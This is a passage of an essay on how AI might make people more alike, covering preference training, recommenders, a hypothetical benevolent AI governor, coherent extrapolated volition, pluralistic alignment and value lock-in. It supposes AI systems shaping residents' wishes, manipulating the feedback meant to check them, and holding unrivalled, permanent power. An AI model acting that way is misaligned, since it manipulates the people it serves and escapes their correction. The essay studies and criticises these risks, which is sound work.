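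In that final training, developers often reward a model for answers that people prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that this can turn a slight majority preference into near uniformity. Suppose a model uses two synonyms equally often, and a share *p* of people prefer the first. In the standard mathematical account, the best-scoring model uses the first word with probability *P*, where

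$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. If 60% of people prefer the first word and β is 0.1, the model will use it 98% of the time. But training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more diverse than the text they should match.

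The model in this example does benefit from uniformity in its own behaviour, since it gets more reward by always choosing the popular word. But it gets no extra reward if its users then choose the same word.

The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* quotes a warning that writers who get better ratings with AI have an incentive to keep using it, even though their stories may become less novel as a group. Each writer gains from a better story, and would probably gain more if everyone else's were different.

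The sameness looks like a side effect under Everitt and colleagues' causal test. If a model gave writers the same help but their stories stayed as varied as they would have been without it, neither the writers nor the model would be worse off. Human variety can therefore fall without a controller that has an incentive to reduce it. This is some evidence for the argument's third premise, that a controller would be able to reduce variety, because AI systems have already made some of people's work more alike without having the goal of changing people. But it is only weak evidence of a strategic incentive, because shared data, similar training and convenience would produce much the same narrowing whether or not any system gained from it.

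Recommenders are a harder case, since the one in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site predicted clicks better when its audience narrowed. To test whether a real recommender has an incentive to narrow its audience, a company could train two versions to predict clicks, one on data from users it had influenced and the other only on records of people who had never seen its recommendations. If both narrowed their audiences equally, the narrowing would probably be a side effect. If the first narrowed its audience more and became more accurate as a result, that would be evidence that it gained from making people easier to predict.

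## What people would lose under a benevolent AI governor

Writers and scientists who use AI may be growing more alike, but that harms people only if the lost differences were worth having. The same would be true in a city run by an AI that wants the residents to live well and keeps them all fed, healthy and safe. What they would still lose depends on how the AI reduces variety.

In the worst case, removing independent actors would kill people. In milder cases, people would lose their say in how the city works. If the AI takes over the hauliers' decisions, the drivers may earn more for shorter hours, but they will no longer decide anything together. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished between freedom from interference and freedom to govern oneself. He observed that people who fought for freedom commonly wanted to govern themselves, even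 under stern laws. An AI might take away the drivers' freedom to govern themselves without ever interfering in their private lives.

Standardizing people's lives takes away some of their options. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man can't get a coat or a pair of boots to fit him unless they are made to his measure or he has a warehouse to choose from. He doubted that a life was easier to fit than a coat. A superintelligent AI, though, might be able to study each person and assign her a life that suited her perfectly.

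The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a good life must be partly of one's own making. In his best-known example, a man has fallen into a pit and has only trivial choices left. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall changes the example. His man has exactly the life he wants, and would have a different one if that were the life he would choose, but he has no control over which life he gets. Wall judges that this life lacks something because the man doesn't shape it. He assumes rather than proves that autonomy makes a life better, so anyone who thinks only satisfaction matters will see no loss.

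If an AI removed surprises, people would lose discoveries and chances to change their minds. Someone who has never heard a fiddle won't ask the AI for fiddle lessons. Mill wanted "different experiments of living" so that people could learn in practice what different ways of life were worth. He expected few of these experiments to improve on established customs, but thought that life would stagnate without those few. But Wall argues that autonomy also needs some stability, which rapid technological and cultural change can threaten. A weaver whose trade disappears can't carry out the plans she made, so an AI that prevented some surprises might help people live as they had chosen.

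Mill's case for experiments depends partly on human ignorance. He thought diversity was good until people became much better at recognizing all sides of the truth, and a superintelligence might claim to have reached that point. But he also thought that people develop judgement only by making choices, as they develop muscles only by using them. Someone who was guided along a good path would never develop it, even if the guide were wise.

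Isaiah Berlin thought that people's ultimate goals conflict, so that more of one good often means less of another. If so, even a perfectly informed AI couldn't identify one life that was best for everyone. He conceded that if people could be sure of reaching a state in which their goals never conflicted, the freedom to choose would lose its central importance. How much people would lose under a wise governor therefore depends on whether their ultimate goals do conflict.

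### Variety that nobody would miss

By Ashby's measure, a city that might have a cholera outbreak has more variety than one that can't, but nobody would want to keep that risk. Similarly, an AI that ended poverty would remove one condition residents can be in, and would give people who had been poor many more things they could do.

Some choices also seem worthless. Berlin accepted that societies are right to make children go to school and to forbid public executions, because he thought ignorance and cruel pleasures were worse than the restraint. He wrote that liberty must be weighed against equality, justice, happiness, security and public order. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things, which implies that a ban on tormenting animals takes nothing of value from anyone.

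*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* criticizes this claim as too strong, and Wall argues that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range of choice. For example, if the AI intercepted every lie before anyone heard it, residents could no longer choose to be honest. This might be a reason to let people lie, but hardly to let them murder.

Under Mill's principle that people may live as they like unless they injure others, the AI could forbid cruelty. The principle gives less guidance about conditions that some people regard as misfortunes and others as part of who they are. Some deaf people, for example, value deafness as the basis of a community with its own language. An AI that prevented deafness in every newborn would spare many people a disability but eventually end that community.

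People in a city without hunger, disease or cruelty could be much freer than people are today, even if the AI standardized their diets. But an AI able to end hunger could probably do so without standardizing anyone's diet, so it is fairer to compare their freedom with what they would have under that AI than with what people have today.

### How a caring governor could still flatten differences

An AI might make people more alike by averaging what they want. Suppose the city's residents split equally into three groups. In the evenings, early risers want silence, musicians want to play in the streets, and traders want a night market. The table shows each group's satisfaction out of 10, and a resident needs at least 6 to be content.

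| Policy | Early risers | Musicians | Traders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence after eight | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Street music until midnight | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Night market until midnight | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Some music and trade, all ending at ten | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A different rule in each group's district | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Ending everything at ten is the best single policy for the whole city, but it leaves nobody content, while separate rules for each district satisfy everyone. Even if noise between districts and the trouble of moving house took 4 points from each resident, they would all still be content.

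An AI that maximized average satisfaction would therefore choose separate rules, if it considered them. It would go wrong if it first averaged the residents' wishes and then served a typical resident who doesn't exist. Developers risk a similar mistake with language models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) notes that training on human feedback often aggregates people's preferences, which may give a model a consensus set of values.

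Small groups are at risk even from an AI that considers separate rules. Suppose early risers make up 90% of the city, and musicians and traders 5% each. Silence everywhere now gives an average of 9, compared with 10 for separate rules. If having separate rules lowered the average by more than 1 point, the AI would impose silence, and the musicians and traders would get nothing they wanted.

An AI might also improve only what it can measure. Suppose it records calories, waiting times and illness, and some families spend two days making a festival stew. By these measures the stew scores 5 and a canteen meal scores 8. If the stew is worth another 5 to the families in ways nobody records, the AI replaces something worth 10 with something worth 8 and reports an improvement. It could ask residents how satisfied they were, but people often don't know what they will miss until it is gone.

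An AI governor might try to prevent conflict by making people more alike. Merging ten groups into three would cut the number of pairs that could quarrel from 45 to 3. The AI could do this without force, through shared schools, a common language and the same holidays. This might save many lives if the groups would otherwise fight. But people who share a language and a religion still quarrel over land, money and love, so the AI would need a way to settle disputes anyway.

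Finally, the AI might shape people's wishes to make them easier to satisfy, as when it persuades the resident in the earlier example to bake at noon instead of midnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which generally concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the act are independent and authentic. The resident would still be free to bake whenever she liked, but she would have lost some autonomy because the AI had shaped what she wanted.

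Berlin remarked that few governments have found it hard to make their subjects want whatever the government wanted, and that slaves who sincerely call themselves free are still slaves. So if an AI persuaded someone to want what it wanted, her later approval would be poor evidence that it had treated her well, since the persuasion could have produced the approval. A better test is whether she would have agreed to the persuasion if the AI had described it beforehand. The AI couldn't avoid all influence on people, though, since even its choice of which music school to open would affect what children grew up to enjoy.

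None of these four mechanisms requires malice, and a governor that understood them might avoid them all if its goal counted the losses.

### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want under better conditions. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and working it out from what Fred says requires extrapolation.

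Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that should make it more cautious:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred will complain whether or not he gets the banana.
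- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred.

Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He would also require much less agreement for the AI to prevent something than to make something specific happen. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, he thinks the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

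The city's AI would therefore not impose a ten o'clock closing time on three groups whose considered wishes still differed, but it might prevent a fire that none of them wanted. As described, the proposal would protect a good deal of variety, even though its name suggests that everyone ends up wanting the same thing.

Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that programming it by ordinary methods would be far beyond hopeless. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic, he wanted the attempt to fail "visibly and safely". *SIAI CV critique* replies that a safe failure wouldn't stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method.

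Berlin saw a political danger in appeals to what people would really want. Revolutionaries, he wrote, often claimed that the "real selves" of the people who resisted them wanted the revolution too. An AI could likewise tell a musician who objected to its curfew that the musician's real self wanted it. Yudkowsky recognized this danger between people, and thought that nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He didn't hold the AI to the same limit, although he wanted its power to compel people to weaken quickly as its extrapolations moved further from their present wishes.

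The extrapolation might also create the agreement that the AI finds. If the AI models people talking to one another for centuries, their dialects and religions may merge in the model, and the AI may conclude that nobody would miss the separate ones. Whether this happens depends on how the AI models their conversations, and the living residents haven't chosen that method.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately. He thought he had confused a procedure for starting an AI with a description of a nice place to live. People would have less to decide under a finished description of the good society than under a good starting procedure, which could return decisions to them.

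### Making room for several sets of values

Later researchers have tried to build systems that don't need people to agree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model can reflect different values. The table lists them, along with what an AI governor might do if it treated the city's evenings the same way.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | What a governor might do |
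|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the whole range of reasonable answers | Describe every reasonable plan for the evenings |
| Steerable | Faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked | Follow each district's own rules |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Pick each night's rule by a lottery weighted by the size of each group |

"Overton" refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. A model that stays inside it may leave out an unpopular view that later generations accept. Mill argued that people should also tolerate tastes with few supporters. Steerable pluralism comes closest to the separate rules that satisfied all three groups. The lottery would represent the groups fairly, but on most nights it would leave most people unhappy.

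Researchers have made some progress with each form. Modular Pluralism (2024) combined a general model with several models of particular communities, and used another model to summarize their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for adapting a model to a group using little information about that group, and opinion surveys that test whether a model's answers match a population's.

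These tests may miss what a governor would do with its power. *Whose Alignment?* examined whether models apply an organization's own policy when they make decisions. In one field, models reached the right answers about equally often, even though some followed the policy much more faithfully than others. Similarly, an AI might spend years running a district as its residents wished, but for reasons that would lead it to act differently in an emergency.

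Describing many views is easier than acting on them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that alignment should aim to represent and navigate conflicting moral outlooks instead of eliminating disagreement. A model that answers questions can give each user a different answer, but a city can't both dam its only river and leave it wild. A pluralistic AI would still need a fair way to make such decisions.

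### Managing disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, propose treating lasting disagreement as normal and focusing on managing it. They criticize what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would all eventually accept the same ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

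The axiom is attractive because, if disagreements about values are mistakes, a superintelligence that reasons well enough could correct them, and its goals would rest on something firmer than its builders' opinions. Leibo and colleagues reply that many disagreements persist even when people have more education and more time to think. They warn that anyone who tries to impose a single true set of values may coerce people who don't share it. They also distrust long abstract arguments as a basis for safety, because a small error in a premise can completely change the conclusion.

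On their account, people live together through laws, conventions and institutions. Drivers with different destinations obey the same traffic rules, and members of a parliament pass laws without sharing values. People may accept a ruling because they respect the court, benefit from the system or would be forced to comply by the state. Conflict becomes dangerous mainly when such institutions stop working, so the AI could keep the peace by running good courts instead of merging the city's groups.

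They recommend that AI systems know the context in which they act, that communities be able to adapt the systems they use, that the systems keep learning from feedback, and that authority over the systems be spread across many centers. Together, these measures would partly counter all four mechanisms by which a caring governor might reduce differences.

Persistent disagreement among real people doesn't show that they would still disagree if they had unlimited time and information, since nobody has observed people in that condition. Leibo and colleagues treat convergence as an optional and doubtful axiom, but don't claim to have refuted it. Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on it less than they suggest, since his AI would leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverged.

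A more serious difficulty is that they want institutions to stop any one party from gaining overwhelming power, which they think is the fundamental danger. Berlin quotes the political thinker Benjamin Constant, who objected to absolute power whoever held it, because "some weights are too heavy for the human hand". A superintelligence with no rival would already have that power. It could share its authority with a hundred councils, but it could also take the authority back, so the city's residents would have to hope that its benevolence lasted.

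Leibo and colleagues consider AI systems powerful enough to manipulate the feedback they receive. They propose designing decentralized feedback that grows stronger when something tries to manipulate it. This is more a goal than a method, and the feedback would have to work before any system became powerful enough to ignore it.

### Groups that restrict their own members

An AI that protected different communities might have to tolerate some that let their members differ very little. Suppose the city has eight strict religious communities of equal size, each of which decides what its members read, where they work and whom they marry. The city then has eight ways of life, or 3 bits of variety, but if nobody can leave their community, each resident has only one available, or 0 bits.

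Mill faced a version of this problem in Mormon polygamy. According to Wall, Mill believed that women entered these marriages freely, yet described the institution as "a riveting of the chains" of half the community. Wall traces the tension to two ideas of an autonomous life. The first requires only that a person choose her life autonomously at the start, while the second, which Wall adopts, requires that she go on making her own decisions. He accepts marriage and other binding commitments as important ways of shaping a life, but objects to those that leave someone without enough options afterwards.

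The AI might therefore let communities keep their rules if it made sure that members could leave. To have a real chance to leave, a young woman would need to know something about life elsewhere and have somewhere to stay, and she might still lose her family. Children need extra protection because they never agreed to the rules. Berlin's remark about compulsory schooling suggests that the AI could require some education, but requiring the same education for every child would make the communities more alike.

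Even a modest right to leave would change a community. If 10% of each generation left and nobody joined, one that otherwise kept its numbers steady would shrink by about 65% over ten generations. The AI would have given individuals more choice while shrinking the communities they could choose from. Some members might also object that they value a life in which people don't treat their faith as one option among many.

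Leibo and colleagues accept that groups enforce rules on their own members, as trade unions do during a strike. Their theory is built around lasting disagreement, but it still needs some rules that hold everywhere. They would let communities shape the AI systems they use within "broader societal constraints", and they mention school desegregation in the United States, which the federal government enforced over local rules.

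A universal right to leave is probably the best candidate, because it restricts communities much less than a common way of life would. But it puts individual choice above group loyalty, and people disagree about that ranking. A governor can't be neutral between a community that forbids leaving and a member who wants to go.

### Locking values in

Human governments eventually change, so people have usually been able to hope that a bad one would end. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make it possible to preserve a set of values almost indefinitely. Institutions built from such systems might pursue those values for millions, or perhaps trillions, of years.

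According to this argument, regimes end because rulers die, their successors want different things, officials rebel or foreign powers invade. An AI doesn't age, and it can keep exact copies of itself. It could compare its goals with theirs and correct any drift. It could staff its institutions with other AIs that shared its goals, and if it had no rival, nobody outside could overthrow it.

Digital copying makes errors extremely rare. Suppose each stored copy of a rule has an independent one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted in any year. If the AI keeps three copies, compares them every year and repairs any that differs from the other two, it loses the rule only if at least two are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion each year.

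Preserving a rule exactly doesn't settle how to apply it to something new. It may be unclear, for example, how a law that protects "families" applies in a society of digital minds. The AI could consult a stored copy of the system that first interpreted the law. That would keep the interpretation constant, but it wouldn't show that the interpretation was a good one.

Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* called the idea that societies could be stable for billions of years one of the weakest parts of its author's wider argument, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. A later report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expanded on the informal notes by Riedel that the article cited. Their conclusion is about whether such stability would be technically feasible, not how likely anyone is to bring it about.

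Lock-in could preserve pluralism as well as end it. For example, the AI might permanently guarantee every resident the right to leave her community, start a new one and criticize the government. Without a guarantee like this, pluralism may not last. If each century brought a 1% chance that one group would gain control and permanently suppress the others, pluralism would have only about a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

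Yet a permanent guarantee would also make the mistakes of the people who wrote it permanent. Mill was one of the strongest defenders of individuality, but he also wrote that most of the world had, properly speaking, no history, because custom ruled it completely. If his contemporaries had locked in their idea of a free society, they might have locked in that judgement too. Berlin warned that any sufficiently inflexible standard will eventually fail to fit some human development.

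A governor could reduce this danger by locking in as little as possible. It might make the right to leave very hard to repeal, but let each generation decide how to eat, spend its evenings and run its schools. It would still need a way to correct the protected rules, and making them easier to correct would also make them easier for a future majority to abolish.

Keeping communities separate also leaves later generations the option of merging them. If the AI merges eight communities by mistake, however, no archive can bring back the people who grew up in them. A governor that is unsure which ways of life are good therefore has reason to preserve more of them than it now sees a use for, provided they don't seriously harm the people living in them.
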